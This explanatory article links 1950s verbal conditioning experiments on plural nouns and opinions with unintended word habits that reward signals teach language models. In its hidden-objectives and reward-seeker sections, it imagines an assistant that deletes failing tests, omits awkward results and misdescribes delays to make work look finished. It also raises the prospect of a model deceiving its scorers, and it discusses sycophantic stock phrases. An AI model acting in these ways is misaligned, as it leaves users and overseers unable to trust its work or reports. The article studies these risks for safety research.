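# Unintended word habits from reward signals, and what they reveal about hidden objectives

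## What does it mean for a reward to teach a model a word?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes learn to favour particular words during training, often ones nobody chose. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers. If a word appears more in high-scoring answers than in low-scoring ones, the model tends to use it more. Psychologists studied a related effect in people in the 1950s. The effect also interests AI safety researchers because scoring that produces an unplanned word habit might also produce an unplanned goal, which would be much harder to notice.

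In *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* (Wilson and Verplanck, 1956), Harvard students visited fellow students in their rooms and asked them to say words one after another, without making sentences. When a speaker said a plural noun, some visitors murmured "mmm-hmmm" or "good", and others made a show of writing the word down. Thirteen of fourteen speakers said plural nouns at a higher rate when the visitors responded this way. The method came from Joel Greenspoon, who described it in *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds* (1955).

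Seventy years later, OpenAI's chatbots began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit largely to a score meant to encourage a playful, "Nerdy" personality. The score tended to be higher when an answer mentioned such creatures.

In both cases, approval follows a kind of word, and words of that kind become more common, but what happens inside the student and the model may be quite different. A student can notice the murmur and wonder what it is for. A language model's score normally doesn't appear in the text the model reads. Instead, a training program uses the score to adjust the numbers inside the model, which slightly changes its next answer.

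### How a score changes the choice of words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the response is complete. After the words "there is a little", for example, the model might give "bug" a probability of 60 per cent, "problem" 20 per cent and "goblin" 0.1 per cent. Even at that low probability, "goblin" would appear about a thousand times in a million such sentences.

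The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call a model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Teaching a model a word means shifting its policy so that responses containing the word become more probable. The model need not like the word or have any information about why it became more frequent.

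Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting it to give higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which two models received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

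A base model already favors some words over others because of the text it was trained on. The later stages of training, called post-training, change those tendencies. In the classic method, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, developers first train the model to imitate well-written answers to questions, token by token. They then score the model's own answers instead.

People can't read fast enough to score every response that training produces, so developers build a *reward model* to do it. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask raters which is better. Then they take a language model, usually a copy of the one in training, and add a small layer so that it outputs a single number instead of a next token. They train this model until its numbers agree with the raters' choices as closely as possible.

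The fitting assumes that the larger the gap between two responses' scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring one. With no gap, the predicted chance is 50 per cent; with a gap of one point it is about 73 per cent, and with two points about 88. If the reward model gave the losing response the higher score, the fitting lowers that score relative to the winner's. Only gaps matter, so a score of three means nothing by itself. Raters usually record which response they preferred but not why, so the reward model has to pick out, from all the differences between winning and losing responses, the features that predict the choice. Some of those features may be particular words.

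In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. InstructGPT's training used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. It also kept the policy fairly close to its starting point, as most such training still does.

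As Lambert explains, the score applies to the whole response, not to individual words. If a clear and correct explanation of a memory leak compares the leak to a goblin and scores well, the update raises the probability of the choices that produced it, including the word "goblin." One such accident should cancel out, because goblins will also appear in poor answers. The effect will not cancel out as easily if goblins appear slightly more often in good answers.

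Reward models are only one source of scores. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the answer with the known one. For code, developers can run tests. Another language model can also judge the response, or a person can score it directly. A *grader* is anything that does the scoring, and the *reward signal* is the resulting number used in training.

Every grader is a proxy for something harder to measure, such as whether the answer helped anyone. A policy trained hard enough for high scores will change in ways that raise its score without helping the user. Lambert lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model" among the common signs of this in early chat models. Lambert considers it still an open research question which fault in the training process produces them. Candidates include the raters' taste and errors in fitting the reward model.

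### Operant conditioning

Psychologists call what happened in the Harvard rooms operant conditioning, in which a consequence follows a behaviour and changes how often it occurs. Hoover and Deitchman (1972) name Greenspoon as one of the early investigators to apply it to speech. Wilson and Verplanck's first experiment illustrates its four basic terms. The *response* was saying any plural noun. The murmur was the *reinforcer*, the consequence that makes a response more frequent. The visitor did nothing for the first hundred words, which gave the *base rate*, the frequency of plural nouns without encouragement. The visitor then reinforced plural nouns for three hundred words and stopped for a hundred. *Extinction* is a decline in the response after reinforcement stops. The rate fell in eight of eleven speakers, which is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce such a result about one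 time in ten. The experimenters suspected that a hundred words were too few to show the full effect.

Base rates limit the method, because a listener can only approve of a word that the speaker says. The same students also tried to reinforce adverbs, but nine of sixteen speakers had used none during the period without encouragement. The same limit applies to a language model in reinforcement learning, where a grader can only score responses that the policy produces. A word with a probability of practically zero gets no chance to be rewarded, whereas "goblin", at 0.1 per cent, does.

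Extinction, the fading of a behavior that is no longer rewarded, carries over less well from people to language models. A person who keeps talking to a silent visitor is still learning from the silence, but a released model with fixed weights learns nothing from its users' indifference. A word that training has made frequent therefore stays frequent until someone trains the model again or writes an instruction against the word.

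### Word habits and hidden objectives

A *word habit* is a word or phrase that a model uses much more than its context calls for. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) gives an example from July 2025, when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asked a user whether it should delete a piece of code. The user typed "Yes please", and Claude Code replied, "You're absolutely right!" Jadhav points out that "Yes please" cannot be right or wrong. He also distinguishes such phrases from the whimsical verbs that Claude Code displays while it is working, which a person wrote and a setting can change.

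One odd reply is not a habit, though. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the subject, defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". It requires repeated observations in comparable contexts and a comparison with other writing that serves similar purposes and readers. The comparison matters because some subjects call for a particular word. A model that writes "intricate" in every second paragraph about watchmaking may have no habit, but one that does so in weather reports probably has. When OpenAI searched its training data for other creatures, it counted raccoons and pigeons as tics but found that most mentions of frogs were justified.

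A *hidden objective*, by contrast, is a goal that guides a model's behaviour across many situations and that its developers neither intended nor know about. Suppose developers train an assistant to do useful work, but their grader is easily impressed by confident reports. The assistant might learn to choose whatever makes the work look finished. It would then delete a failing test when programming, leave out an awkward result when doing research, and describe a delay as a planned pause when writing to a client. These actions share no vocabulary, but they all make the work look finished. "Hidden" means only that the developers don't know about the objective, and the model need not be concealing it.

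*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses "motivation" more loosely, to include even a tendency to close every bracket that the code has opened. A word habit could count as a motivation in that sense, but it would still be far from an objective in the sense used here, because it affects only the use of that word.

### Three explanations of one habit

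Suppose a programming assistant opens a third of its replies with "You're absolutely right!" Training could have produced this habit in at least three ways.

The phrase itself may have earned the reward. If raters slightly preferred replies that began by agreeing with them, the reward model could have scored those three words higher, and training would then have made the policy more likely to begin with them. On this account, the policy has a strong tendency to start replies with the phrase, and there is nothing further to find. That would explain why the phrase appears after "Yes please", where agreement makes no sense.

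Or the model might choose its words according to what it predicts the grader will reward, and use the phrase because it predicts that flattery will work. Researchers call such a model a reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the classic reward-seeker as one that aims for high reward on the current episode, meaning the task that the grader is about to score. Some of the Harvard speakers explained their word choices this way. One told the experimenter, "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them".

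The third possibility is that the reward favoured a style, and the model learned the phrase as part of it. Raters may have liked warm and encouraging replies in general. In the text the model first learned from, warm and encouraging people say "you're absolutely right" more often than curt people do, so rewarding the style makes the phrase more likely, even if the phrase itself never raised a score. The goblins seem to be partly an example of this, since the reward was for playfulness, although the grader also seems to have somewhat favoured mentions of the creatures themselves.

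All three accounts predict the same count, but only the approval account involves anything like a hidden objective, so the habit alone does not show that a model has one. The absence of the habit doesn't rule out a hidden objective either, because a model that pursued approval by quietly deleting failed tests could still write in plain prose.

The explanations predict different behavior when conditions change. If we tell the assistant that its grader marks down flattery, a reward-seeker should drop the phrase, while a fixed tendency to open with it should mostly survive. If we ask for brusque replies, a phrase that depends on warmth should become less common. Real cases are likely to be messier. An assistant with no interest in reward may still take the remark about the grader as an instruction and comply. OpenAI also found that goblins became more common even in responses written without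 the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in those written with it, so a word learned as part of a style can apparently persist without that style. Several causes can also operate in one model at once. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a patchwork of narrow motives a kludge, and they argue that in principle it could earn as much reward as a single-minded pursuit of reward would.

It matters which explanation is true because the model's later behaviour may depend on it. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results after release, depending on the motive behind it. A model with a patchwork of habits tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to carry out an effective, novel plan. A capable model that pursues reward itself has a reason to look for new ways of getting it,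 some of which could involve deceiving the people who do the scoring.

Researchers with enough transcripts can count how often a model writes "goblin", but they can't read its objective from the text in the same way. A word habit is evidence of a hidden objective only if the habit is more likely in a model that has the objective than in one that lacks it. Models without the objective have many chances to pick up the same habit, through rewards for particular phrases or styles.

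## What did the verbal conditioning experiments find?

Verbal conditioning means getting someone to use a kind of word or statement more often by responding to it with approval. By the end of the 1960s, psychologists had published several hundred studies of it. Most found that approval worked on average, but the size of the effect varied greatly between speakers, and other researchers could not reproduce the result of one of the best-known experiments.

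### Greenspoon's words and Taffel's sentences

Greenspoon started from a question about psychotherapy. Many therapists at the time followed Carl Rogers, whose "non-directive" method was supposed to leave the client in charge of the conversation. According to *Greenspoon, Joel*, a short online biography from behavioranalysishistory, Greenspoon argued that these therapists reinforced their clients' behaviour by murmuring "um-hmm" and "uh-huh". If so, they were steering the conversation, whether or not they meant to.

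Greenspoon tested the idea on a task much simpler than therapy. He told each speaker to say all the words that came to mind, in any order, without forming phrases or sentences. In one group, the experimenter murmured "mmm-hmm" immediately after every plural noun. Plural nouns were the *response class*, the set of responses the experimenter had chosen to reward. A control group did the same task and heard nothing. In fifty-minute sessions, the speakers who heard the murmur said more than twice as many plural nouns, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Verbal Conditioning*.

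Other speakers heard a disapproving "huh-uh" after their plural nouns. EBSCO reports that they then said fewer plural nouns, but Thaver's *Relationship of Generalization to Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* (1966) reports that "huh-uh" had no effect. Greenspoon briefly interviewed everyone afterwards and excluded anyone who had connected the murmur with plural nouns from the analysis. Later researchers disputed this exclusion at length.

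Greenspoon also tried rewarding all words that were not plural nouns, but this had a smaller effect. Thompson (1973), in *Shaping Appropriate Verbal Responses in a Social Situation*, gives Greenspoon's likely explanation that those words were already so common that they had little room to increase. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of a speaker's words are not plural nouns. Rewarding those words could raise their share by at most about 11 per cent, while rewarding plural nouns could raise theirs as much as tenfold.

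Taffel (1955), who was studying anxiety, designed a more restricted task. The experimenter presented index cards one at a time, each with a past-tense verb and six pronouns: I, you, he, she, they and we. The speaker had to make up a sentence that contained the verb and began with one of the pronouns. The experimenter said nothing for the first twenty cards, to establish a base rate, and then said "good" whenever a sentence began with "I" or "we". Speakers came to use those two pronouns more often than a group that received no approval.

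The cards required every sentence to begin with one of six words, so speakers could always choose a rewarded one, and experimenters could count them without using judgement. Greenspoon later objected that the task had lost an important effect, the spread of a habit to words that have not been rewarded. When the rewarded class is plural nouns, approval for "dogs" can make a speaker more likely to say "chairs" as well, but a class of two fixed pronouns has no other words for the habit to spread to.

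Most later experiments used one of these two procedures or a variant. Thaver lists versions in which people told stories, described ink blots or chose between hostile and neutral verbs, and in which a bell, a light or a cigarette replaced the murmur. Meyer and Crum, in *Verbal conditioning with "positive" and "positive and negative" reinforcement*, used a variant of Greenspoon's task with nouns for living creatures and randomly assigned thirty people to three groups. The people who heard "mmm-hmm" after such nouns came to say them faster than the control group did. Those who also heard "huh-uh" after other nouns changed fastest.

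### Wilson and Verplanck's two experiments

The Harvard students' first experiment shows the size of the effect better, because *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* reports the spread as well as the average. Each speaker was told that the study was about college students' vocabulary, then got curt instructions: "Say words. Do not repeat. Do not count. Do not say sentences." They then said eight hundred words, at a median of 21 a minute. In the first round of approval, either plural nouns or adverbs were approved, and in the second, after the pause, the other type was.

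Among the fourteen speakers whom visitors rewarded for plural nouns, the median increase was 95 per cent, so a typical speaker nearly doubled the rate. The smallest change was 6 per cent and the largest 2,800. These percentages depend on the starting point. Going from one plural noun per hundred words to eleven is a 1,000 per cent increase, while going from thirty to forty is a 33 per cent increase, though both add ten. The visitor's approval changed which words speakers said but did not noticeably change how fast they talked. Visibly writing a word down worked about as well as murmuring, raising the rate in six of seven speakers compared with all seven for murmuring.

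Adverbs gave a more lopsided result. Nine speakers had used none at the start, so visitors could not try the reward with them, and two visitors gave up without going on to plural nouns. Six of the other seven speakers increased their rate, with a median rise of 500 per cent. Adverbs seem to have been quite easy to reinforce once a speaker used any, though a single one may not be enough. Thompson reports that Salzinger and Pisoni suggested a listener has to reward a verbal response eight to ten times before the rate reliably changes.

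Experimenters can use shaping to produce a response whose base rate is zero. They reward whatever the person already does that is closest to the target, then reward only closer and closer responses until the target itself appears. Verplanck describes the technique in *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior*, in which student experimenters awarded points by tapping a pencil on the table. By shaping, an experimenter could get people to repeat a nearly nonsensical sentence about who had said what to whom, which they were very unlikely to say otherwise.

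In the second Harvard experiment, visitors rewarded words for their meaning instead of their grammar. Half the visitors approved of any word to do with travel, and half approved of any to do with living things. Speakers said a hundred words without reward, three hundred with it, and then two hundred without it. The rewarded kind of word became more common in fourteen of sixteen speakers, with a median increase of 175 per cent and a range from 13 to 7,600 per cent.

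In the first experiment, people might have said plural nouns more often in the fourth minute than in the first simply because they had run out of obvious singular nouns. In the second experiment, each group served as a check on the other. Travel words did not become significantly more common while the visitor was rewarding living things, or vice versa, so the passage of time cannot explain the increase in rewarded words.

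Rewarding words for living things had a much stronger effect than rewarding travel words. All seven speakers in the living-things group used more of the rewarded words, with a median increase of 600 per cent, compared with seven of nine speakers and 92 per cent in the travel group. The groups were too small for this difference to be strong evidence, but it fits a later finding by McBrearty and colleagues (1963). *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* (Dixon, 1966) reports their finding that people learned more readily when the rewarded words clearly belonged together. "Horse", "oak" and "uncle" all name living things, a more obvious link than the one between "ticket" and "Peru".

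When the approval stopped, the rate fell in thirteen of sixteen speakers, by a median of 45 per cent. This is much better evidence of extinction than the first experiment gave, probably because the silent period was twice as long. The habit did not vanish, though. If a speaker started at ten travel words per hundred, the median rise would take the rate to about 27 and the median fall would then bring it down to about 15, still about 50 per cent above the starting rate. This is only a rough guide, because the two medians need not come from the same speaker.

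### Learning part of what the listener rewarded

Some speakers did not learn the kind of word that the visitor meant to reward. When the visitors asked fifteen speakers at the end what they could tell about the experiment, thirteen mentioned the approval. Ten of those thirteen could not correctly name the kind of word that had earned it, but five of the ten named a narrower or partly overlapping kind. When the visitor was rewarding travel words, answers included "geographic locations" and words to do with transportation. When the visitor was rewarding words for living things, one answer was "biological terms".

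Wilson and Verplanck concluded that, for such people, the response that had become more frequent was the narrower class. The evidence comes from the speakers' accounts, since the visitors' tallies put all travel words together. This could happen because a speaker who names only cities and countries gets a murmur every time. The speaker can't tell from the murmurs whether the visitor is rewarding place names or travel words in general, and so has no reason to try "luggage". A count of travel words would make the experiment look successful whichever class the speaker had learned.

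Conversely, rewarding a word can change the whole subject of a conversation. In *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior*, an experimenter who rewarded any sentence containing an author's name got a long discussion of literary figures. Another experimenter rewarded words for members of the speaker's family. The speaker suddenly protested, "You've got me talking about my family, and it's none of your business", sat in silence, and then changed the subject. The speaker later turned out to have been worrying about an alcoholic brother.

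A speaker may learn something other than the response class the experimenter defined. The same can happen in training a language model. OpenAI's models, for example, picked up an unintended habit of mentioning goblins.

### Opinions in conversation

The people saying words aloud in these experiments knew that they were taking part in something. In *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955), Verplanck tested whether approval would work on people who thought they were just talking. Seventeen students from a psychology course started conversations with 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, but also an uncle, a date and a stranger. They talked in student rooms, in restaurants, in a hospital ward and once over the telephone, about subjects from Marxism to Liberace.

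The response class was statements of opinion, which had to begin with a phrase like "I think", "I believe" or "It seems to me" to count. For the first ten minutes, the student asked only an occasional neutral question and secretly counted statements by doodling or making marks in the margin of a book. For the next ten minutes, the student agreed with every opinion ("Yes, you're right") or paraphrased it. For the last ten, the student either disagreed with each opinion or stopped responding. To control for the passage of time, in seven of the 24 conversations the student instead agreed in the first period, stayed silent in the second, and agreed again in the third.

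In the main groups, the median share of statements that were opinions rose from 32 per cent to 56 per cent under approval, then fell to 33 per cent afterwards. In the control group it fell from 57 per cent to 30 per cent, then rose to 60 per cent. All 24 speakers offered a larger share of opinions when the student approved of them, and 21 offered a smaller share when the approval stopped. None showed any sign of knowing they were in an experiment, although some got angry when their friend suddenly became disagreeable.

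If approval made no difference, the chance of all 24 speakers moving in the same direction would be about one in 17 million, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. The counts may be unreliable, however, because the student trying to raise the number of opinions also decided, during the conversation, what counted as one, and only one of the seventeen students had a tape recorder. Verplanck dismissed "without hesitation" the idea that the students had invented their data, citing their earlier work and the consistency of the results. He also doubted that their expectations had affected what they heard, since some had been openly sceptical beforehand, but he said that repeating the experiment with recordings would settle both questions.

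The consistency argument is weak because students who knew the expected result and wrote down numbers to match it would also have produced consistent results.

Azrin and colleagues (1961) then tried to repeat Verplanck's experiment, first by copying his method closely with nineteen student experimenters. Only two followed the procedure, and Azrin's team found evidence that some of the others had made up part or all of their data. The researchers next tried four experienced experimenters, none of whom could complete the experiment. When these experimenters did not react to what people said, all twelve of their conversation partners left the room within ten minutes. Ulrich (1962) used 151 student experimenters. About one in five followed the procedure to the end, and their completed sessions showed no significant effect of either giving or withdrawing approval.

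This doesn't prove that Verplanck's own students cheated, and they already had a good deal of practice at conditioning rats and humans. But his reasons for ruling out cheating look much weaker now that another group of students has cheated on the same assignment. The small number of walkouts also casts doubt on his results, since only seven of his 24 speakers broke off early and the rest sat through ten minutes of silence or contradiction. Ulrich's null result is more direct evidence against the effect itself, because it comes from sessions that followed the rules. Agreement may well make people more opinionated, but these conversations are poor evidence for it.

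The word-naming experiments at Harvard had some of the same weaknesses, because students who knew the purpose tallied their friends' words by hand. But plural nouns are much easier to recognise than opinions, and other researchers got similar results with control groups and simpler tasks.

### How easily could others reproduce the effect?

Wilson and Verplanck wrote that the Greenspoon effect "is easily reproduced", but Verplanck's experience as a teacher had been more discouraging. *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior* describes a year when students in an introductory laboratory class tried to reproduce the plural-noun result with a smile, "Mmmm" or "Good". A few students succeeded with some of their speakers, but most failed with every speaker they tried.

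Verplanck noticed "casually" that the successful student experimenters seemed to be the best-looking, most mature and most socially acceptable ones. He inferred that the method worked when the speaker cared what the experimenter did. So he changed the instructions to tell speakers that their job was to earn points, that a tap of the pencil meant a point, and that they should write each point down. Failures became much less common, although about a third of the students still had no success with their first speaker.

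That repair changes what the experiment can show. A person told to "try to get as many as possible" has a goal before the first tap and will look for whatever produces points, so it is hardly surprising that they learn. The original claim was more interesting because Greenspoon's speakers were not told to please anyone.

Thompson reports that about a quarter of the studies in Krasner's 1958 review found no increase in the rewarded responses. The true rate of failure was probably higher, since students seldom publish experiments that find no effect. Spielberger and DeNike (1962) did publish one, and described it in the title as a failure to replicate the effect.

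Part of the trouble was that the effect of even a standard sign of approval depended on who gave it and who received it. Thompson describes a reanalysis by Mandler and Kaplan (1956), who looked at speakers individually and found that "mmm-hmm" encouraged some and put others off. In an experiment by Kanfer (1958), one of the largest differences was between experimenters, despite precautions to limit their interaction with the speakers.

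Verplanck himself later complained, in *Verbal concept "Mediators" as simple operants*, that the standard experiments tested two things at once: whether a set of words such as plural nouns behaves as a single response, and whether "mmm-hmm" keeps working as a reward. If a speaker's rate of plural nouns doesn't change, plural nouns may not behave as a single response, or "mmm-hmm" may have stopped working as a reward, and researchers can't tell which from the experiment.

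The second uncertainty does not apply to language models, because the training program fixes how a high score changes the policy, regardless of how impressive the scorer is. The first uncertainty remains, because the score does not determine which features of a response training will strengthen.

The evidence suggests that approval can change people's choice of words, often by a large amount, but much less reliably than the phrase "easily reproduced" implies. It worked best when the experimenters were practised, the speakers were willing and the category of words was clear.

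### Did the habits spread to other tasks?

A hidden objective guides behaviour across many situations, so it matters whether rewarding words in one task changed anything outside that task. Psychologists call such a spread generalization. Thaver collected the studies that had looked for it, and some found it while others did not.

Timmons (1959) rewarded people for saying words related to buildings and then asked them to draw anything they liked. Their drawings had more to do with buildings than those of people who had received no reward. Oakes and colleagues (1961) gave discussion groups a case study of a patient and three hypotheses about the patient's behaviour. The experimenters rewarded comments that supported one hypothesis or opposed the other two. When they later asked the members individually which hypothesis was best, people tended to choose the one that the rewards had favoured.

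Insko (1965) separated the two occasions more thoroughly. Interviewers telephoned students and rewarded favourable remarks about a local Hawaiian festival. Later, in class, the students filled in a questionnaire on various issues, which included a few scattered questions about the festival. Those rewarded for praising the festival still thought well of it. In Krumboltz and Thoresen (1964), the effect seemed to extend to what students did as well as what they said. Counsellors rewarded students for talking about finding information on colleges and careers, and the students afterwards looked for more of it, for example by writing to colleges.

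The reward may have played a smaller part in these results than it appears. Someone who has spent a session saying "tower" and "barn" might draw a building simply because buildings are on their mind. Comparing them with unrewarded people, who had said fewer such words, cannot show whether the approval or the repeated words led to the drawing. A better control would be a group that said just as many building words without any approval. People who have just praised a festival on the telephone may stand by their remarks to be consistent. A counsellor who responds warmly to a student's plan to write to a college is also advising the student to do it.

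Other researchers found no spread. J. M. Rogers (1960) used approval in interviews to change how often people made certain statements about themselves, but their scores on later personality tests did not change to match. Drennen (1963) rewarded people for using the future tense when they made up sentences, then gave them a similar sentence-completion task with some of the same cues. The future tense did not carry over. Greenspoon, working with Ward (1960), found that the effect disappeared when the experimenter and surroundings changed. When clinicians rewarded a patient for talking without delusions, the delusional talk became less frequent, but not in front of other therapists.

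The successful transfers between tasks mostly involved a subject or an opinion, which people can easily carry from one task to another. The failures included a verb tense and anxiety scores. This difference may be real, but it rests on a few small studies with different tasks and rewards, and Thaver judged the question still ambiguous in 1966. The drawings, questionnaires and sentence tasks also didn't measure whether speakers had become more eager for approval in general, which would be the closest human parallel to a model that seeks reward.

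## Did people learn without knowing what was rewarded?

Greenspoon wanted to know whether approval worked on people who hadn't noticed what it was for, so he left out of his analysis anyone who had connected the murmur with plural nouns. Psychologists call the rule that connects a response to its reward the *contingency*. In Greenspoon's experiment, the rule was that saying a plural noun led to a murmur. A speaker who can state that rule, or one close to it, has *awareness*. The main dispute in the field became whether Greenspoon's remaining speakers really lacked awareness, and psychologists still argue over a narrower version of the question.

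In Thaver's account, followers of B. F. Skinner, whose work with laboratory animals supplied the method, held that a reward automatically strengthens the response it follows, whether or not the learner notices. Cognitive psychologists held that the speaker treats the murmur as a clue, works out what the experimenter seems to want, and decides whether to supply it. Both sides expected the murmur to lead speakers to say more plural nouns. If the cognitive psychologists were right, though, the experiments showed little about conditioning and a good deal about how people work out what is wanted and choose to cooperate.

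### From learning curves to interviews

The argument was older than Greenspoon's experiment. *The Role of Awareness in Verbal Learning* (Bulgarella, 1965) traces it to Thorndike and Rock, who in 1934 read words aloud and asked people to reply to each with the first word that came to mind. The experimenter said "right" if the reply was a word that might come next in a sentence, and "wrong" if it was related in meaning. People gradually gave more replies of the first kind. Thorndike and Rock reasoned that anyone who had worked out the rule would have improved suddenly, so these people must have learned without working it out.

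Irwin and colleagues then repeated the experiment but told some people the rule. Those people also improved gradually. Gradual improvement therefore doesn't show that a learner is unaware of the rule, and later researchers instead asked people what they knew. In Philbrick and Postman (1955), for example, people answered each word with a number, and the correct number was one less than the number of letters in the word. People who never managed to state this rule still improved, though less than those who did.

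By 1958 the case for learning without awareness looked strong. According to Thaver, Krasner reviewed 31 studies that year and found no evidence of awareness in 29 of them. But much depended on how the experimenters had asked about awareness. A person who has half noticed something in a stranger's odd experiment may well answer "not really" to a general question about what was going on. Wilson and Verplanck's first experiment at Harvard had already given some reason for doubt. One speaker told the visitor that "for a while you liked nouns". Twelve of the fourteen speakers mentioned the murmuring or the note-taking, and six correctly named the kind of word that had prompted it.

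Levin (1961), a student of the psychologist Charles Spielberger, tested the interviews used to judge awareness. Sixty people made up sentences from Taffel's cards and heard "good" when a sentence began with "I" or "we". Levin then asked them a few general questions, followed by a longer set of specific ones. Levin identified three people as aware from the short interview and sixteen more from the longer one. When Levin excluded only the first three, the others seemed to have learned without awareness, but when all nineteen were excluded, the remaining 41 showed no learning as a group.

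Some people noticed the approval for only one of the two rewarded pronouns, and they used only that pronoun more often. This is harder to explain away than the head count, because if hearing "good" strengthened both pronouns automatically, people who noticed only the reward for "I" should also have said "we" more often.

Spielberger's group found the same pattern in several more experiments. In one, which failed to replicate Greenspoon's effect, they matched the base rates of the rewarded and control groups more carefully than Greenspoon had, and the unaware speakers did no better than the controls. In another, aware people who strongly wanted to hear "good" learned more than aware people who didn't care. Paul, Eriksen and Humphreys (1962) used a more tempting reward than praise. They kept people in a chamber at 105 degrees Fahrenheit and sent in a puff of cool air whenever they made a particular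 movement, such as one of the face or mouth. Almost everyone wanted the air, but only those who had noticed what produced it made the movement more often.

An interview at the end can't show when a person became aware of what was rewarded. DeNike (1964) therefore interrupted speakers after every 25 words and asked them to write down their thoughts about the experiment. The first sign of awareness in these notes came in the same block of 25 words as the first gain in performance. If people had learned automatically and become aware only by looking back, the gain would probably have come earlier. But at the Harvard speakers' pace, 25 words take more than a minute, so either could have come first within the block. Asking people every minute or so what they think is going on also encourages them to look for a rule.

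The long interviews were open to a similar objection. Thaver suspected that, with enough questions about a simple task, even people who had learned nothing might state the rule. Greenspoon compared the problem to the chicken and the egg, since speakers might have learned because they were aware or become aware because they had learned. The second possibility could even explain Levin's pronoun results. Someone whose use of "I" had risen automatically would have heard "good" after it repeatedly, and would be more likely to mention that pronoun when the interviewer asked.

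*Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* (Leftwich, Nawas and Siegel, 1969) replaced the interview with an objective test meant to avoid these criticisms. Again, only people who were aware of what was rewarded improved. Extra trials neither made more people aware nor improved performance. This counts against the automatic account, which predicts that more rewards should further strengthen the rewarded response. The test makes it less likely that leading questions produced the link between awareness and learning, but it doesn't show which caused the other.

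### A wrong rule that still earned approval

Some of the most informative speakers had the rule wrong. Dulany (1961) repeated Greenspoon's experiment, rewarding plural nouns with a murmur. Dixon reports that no speaker could say afterwards that plural nouns had earned the murmur, so all of them were unaware by Greenspoon's standard. But 34 thought the experimenter was studying how they associated words, and 11 of them also said the murmur came when they stayed in the same category.

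Dulany then compared the speakers by what they had believed. Plural nouns increased clearly among those who thought they should stay in one category, and moderately among those who had mentioned only associations. Those with no idea did not differ significantly from speakers who had heard no murmur.

A speaker could do well with the wrong rule. Suppose the speaker says "diamonds", hears a murmur, and guesses that the experimenter likes jewels. The speaker continues with "rubies" and "pearls" and hears two more. If the first word had been "diamond", there would have been no murmur and no reason to stay with jewels. People tend to keep the same grammatical form when they list things, so staying in a rewarded category produces more plurals. Psychologists call such a guess a *correlated hypothesis*. It is wrong about what is being rewarded, but it still earns reward because it overlaps with the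 right rule.

Dulany's result undermines Greenspoon's way of sorting speakers, because someone who can't say that plural nouns were rewarded may still be deliberately following a rule. An interviewer who listens only for "plural nouns" will miss it. As with the travel words at Harvard, no one could have told from the tally alone which rule people were following.

Correlated hypotheses don't explain every result. DeNike and Spielberger (1963) separated people who had the correct rule from people who had a wrong but potentially helpful one, and only the first group improved significantly. Greenspoon had a simpler explanation for speakers like Dulany's. Saying "diamonds" makes "rubies" a likely next word, so approval might strengthen a whole run of words without the speaker deciding anything. When questioned, some speakers would look back over what they had said and describe the run as a rule.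 Dulany's data can't exclude this, because the speakers gave their hypotheses only after the session.

### From noticing to intending

Dulany (1962) distinguished three things that had all been called "awareness". For a speaker working through Taffel's cards, the *reinforcement hypothesis* is a belief about what earns approval, for instance that "good" follows sentences beginning with "I". The *behavioural hypothesis* is a belief about what the experimenter wants, such as more sentences beginning with "I". The *behavioural intention* is the decision to produce them.

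A person can have some of these without the others. A speaker might notice that the experimenter says "good" after "I" but take it as politeness, or might know what the experimenter wants and refuse to do it. In Dulany's theory, the two hypotheses affect what people say only through the intention, so the intention should predict performance best.

The correlation with performance was .36 for the reinforcement hypothesis, .57 for the behavioural hypothesis and .71 for the intention, and each was significantly higher than the one before. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people on one measure that the other can account for. What people thought earned approval therefore accounts for about 13 per cent of the differences in performance, and what they said they intended accounts for about 50 per cent.

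The numbers fit Dulany's chain but don't establish it. People reported their intentions after the task, and someone who has just begun forty sentences with "I" could easily conclude that they had meant to. Intending to say a word is also so close to saying it that a high correlation between the two is not very surprising. The theory does explain why noticing a reward is sometimes not enough to change what a person says.

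Hare, Hislop and Lattey (1964) rewarded people's choices among pictures. According to Thaver, people noticed what the experimenter was rewarding and reported trying not to let it bias them, but their choices still shifted in the rewarded direction. This is a problem for a theory in which people's intentions determine their responses. It isn't learning without awareness, though, since these people knew what was being rewarded.

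### Verplanck's card sorters

In *Unaware of where's awareness*, the shorter 1962 version of *Verbal concept “Mediators” as simple operants*, Verplanck compared the dispute to a barroom brawl. He objected that calling people "aware" explained nothing until someone showed how awareness affects behaviour, which Dulany tried to do with his chain. Verplanck proposed treating a stated rule as verbal behaviour that an experimenter could reward like any other.

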